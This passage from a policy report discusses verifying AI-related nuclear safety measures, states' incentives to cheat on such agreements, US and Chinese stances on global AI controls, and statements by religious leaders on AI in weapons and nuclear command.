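In the drill, observers could send false data into a training copy of the warning system and watch whether officers telephone the sensor crews. They would not need to see the code or the real sensors. Hardware separation offers the best evidence because it is physical. It is fairly easy to demonstrate, on a sample missile, a launch circuit that works only when two people turn keys and has no connection to any computer network. Separation is less useful for early warning, because the purpose of that software is to inform people.

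None of these checks would satisfy someone who expects systematic cheating. How much that matters depends on what a government would gain by cheating. A government that secretly skipped its safety tests would mainly increase its risk of starting a war by accident, so it has a reason to comply even if its rival does not. Secretly automating a launch would bring little bargaining power, because a threat can't frighten an enemy who doesn't know about it. Secret automation would still be useful to a government that wants guaranteed retaliation more than it wants to deter anyone.

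A state could gain a large military advantage by cheating on limits on finding submarines or breaking into command networks, and its rival might learn of the cheating only in a war. Safety procedures can do some good with hardly any verification, but these limits are likely to need much better verification than anyone has proposed.

Nobody could punish a major nuclear state that broke the rules, because the five recognised nuclear powers can all veto action in the UN Security Council. In practice the other side would retaliate by leaving the agreement, and that threat deters cheating only while both sides value the agreement's benefits.

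### The American objection to global controls

The United States has promised to reject UN attempts to control AI, which it considers a violation of its sovereignty. All nine nuclear states would probably accept this argument against allowing international inspectors inside nuclear command centres. The argument is weaker against agreements between rivals, since the United States signed these with the Soviet Union for decades and is now discussing them with China. It does not apply to safety tests that a government sets for itself.

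China argues that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it may resist any agreement that resembles American limits on advanced chips. AsiaOne notes that China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons, while the US government spreads the work across several agencies.

Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that governments can rebuild the old treaty system in a world with three nuclear "peers", but sees more potential for agreements on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons. There is some support for this view, since China joined the United States in affirming human control of nuclear decisions while refusing American proposals to negotiate limits on its arsenal. Both countries may find the subject easier because the agreements so far have not required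 them to give anything up. Firmer measures would test whether they are still willing to agree when they have to accept real limits.

### Religious leaders

Pope Leo XIV warned against integrating AI into weapons in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. On 2 December he asked Nobel peace laureates to help make AI "an instrument of peace", according to Catholic Standard's *Pope Leo XIV urges Nobel laureates*. The Rome Declaration's phrase "unarmed and disarming peace" comes from him. Besides addressing nuclear command, the declaration calls for ways to coordinate a slowdown of advanced AI and for the elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time.

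The Catholic Church once accepted nuclear deterrence, but Pope Francis condemned even the possession of nuclear weapons in 2017. Letman (2026) interviewed John Wester, the archbishop of Santa Fe, whose parishioners include staff of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Wester thinks it is more naive to expect luck to hold than to seek disarmament. Letman also spoke to Anna Ikeda of Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist movement that has campaigned against nuclear weapons since the 1950s. She said automated killing raises the question of whether people will lose control of their capacity to destroy.

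Some religious bodies want much stricter limits than governments have discussed. In June the World Council of Churches signed a call for states and companies to stop using AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. World Council of Churches' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare* (2026) includes decision-support systems and large language models among the tools covered. These limits would rule out Maven and remove the pressure that fast targeting puts on reviewers, but they might also remove software that could warn reviewers about a school on an old target list.

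Other groups focus on the weapons themselves. In April, 109 organisations endorsed the *Joint Interfaith Statement on the Occasion of the 11th Review Conference* (2026), which calls for verifiable reductions and a halt to new warheads and does not mention AI. Most of the organisations are Christian, with some Buddhist, Gandhian and interfaith groups. None is clearly Jewish or Muslim, though Israel, Iran and Pakistan are among the countries where religious support for restraint would matter most.

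The Vatican's appeal for ethical AI has drawn a wider range of supporters. Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* reports that Jewish and Muslim leaders had joined it, and that Hindu, Buddhist, Zoroastrian and Bahá'í leaders gathered in Hiroshima for the same cause. The appeal is about AI in general, so their support does not commit them to any position on nuclear command.

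Religious leaders can't enforce any of this, and heads of state have often ignored them. Letman reports that Donald Trump falsely accused Leo of supporting a nuclear-armed Iran. Clergy might have more influence over a crowd than over a president. If a fake video showed a shrine burning, its caretakers could film it intact, and clerics from both communities could share the film within the hour. Nobody seems to have tested how well this works, and it would depend on finding clerics whom both sides still trusted once fighting had started.
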